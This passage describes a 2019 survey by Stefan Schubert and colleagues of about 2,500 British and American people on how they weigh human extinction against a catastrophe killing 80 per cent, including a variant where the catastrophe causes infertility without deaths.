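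Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested something closer to the three-generation case in 2019, when they studied how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States think about extinction. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity, and one that killed everyone. Fewer than a quarter of those given this version thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from none to 80. When the catastrophe instead made people infertile without killing them, nearly half thought so. With no deaths to distract them, more people saw the end of humanity as a loss in its own right, although the researchers did not tell them that anyone would come after humanity.
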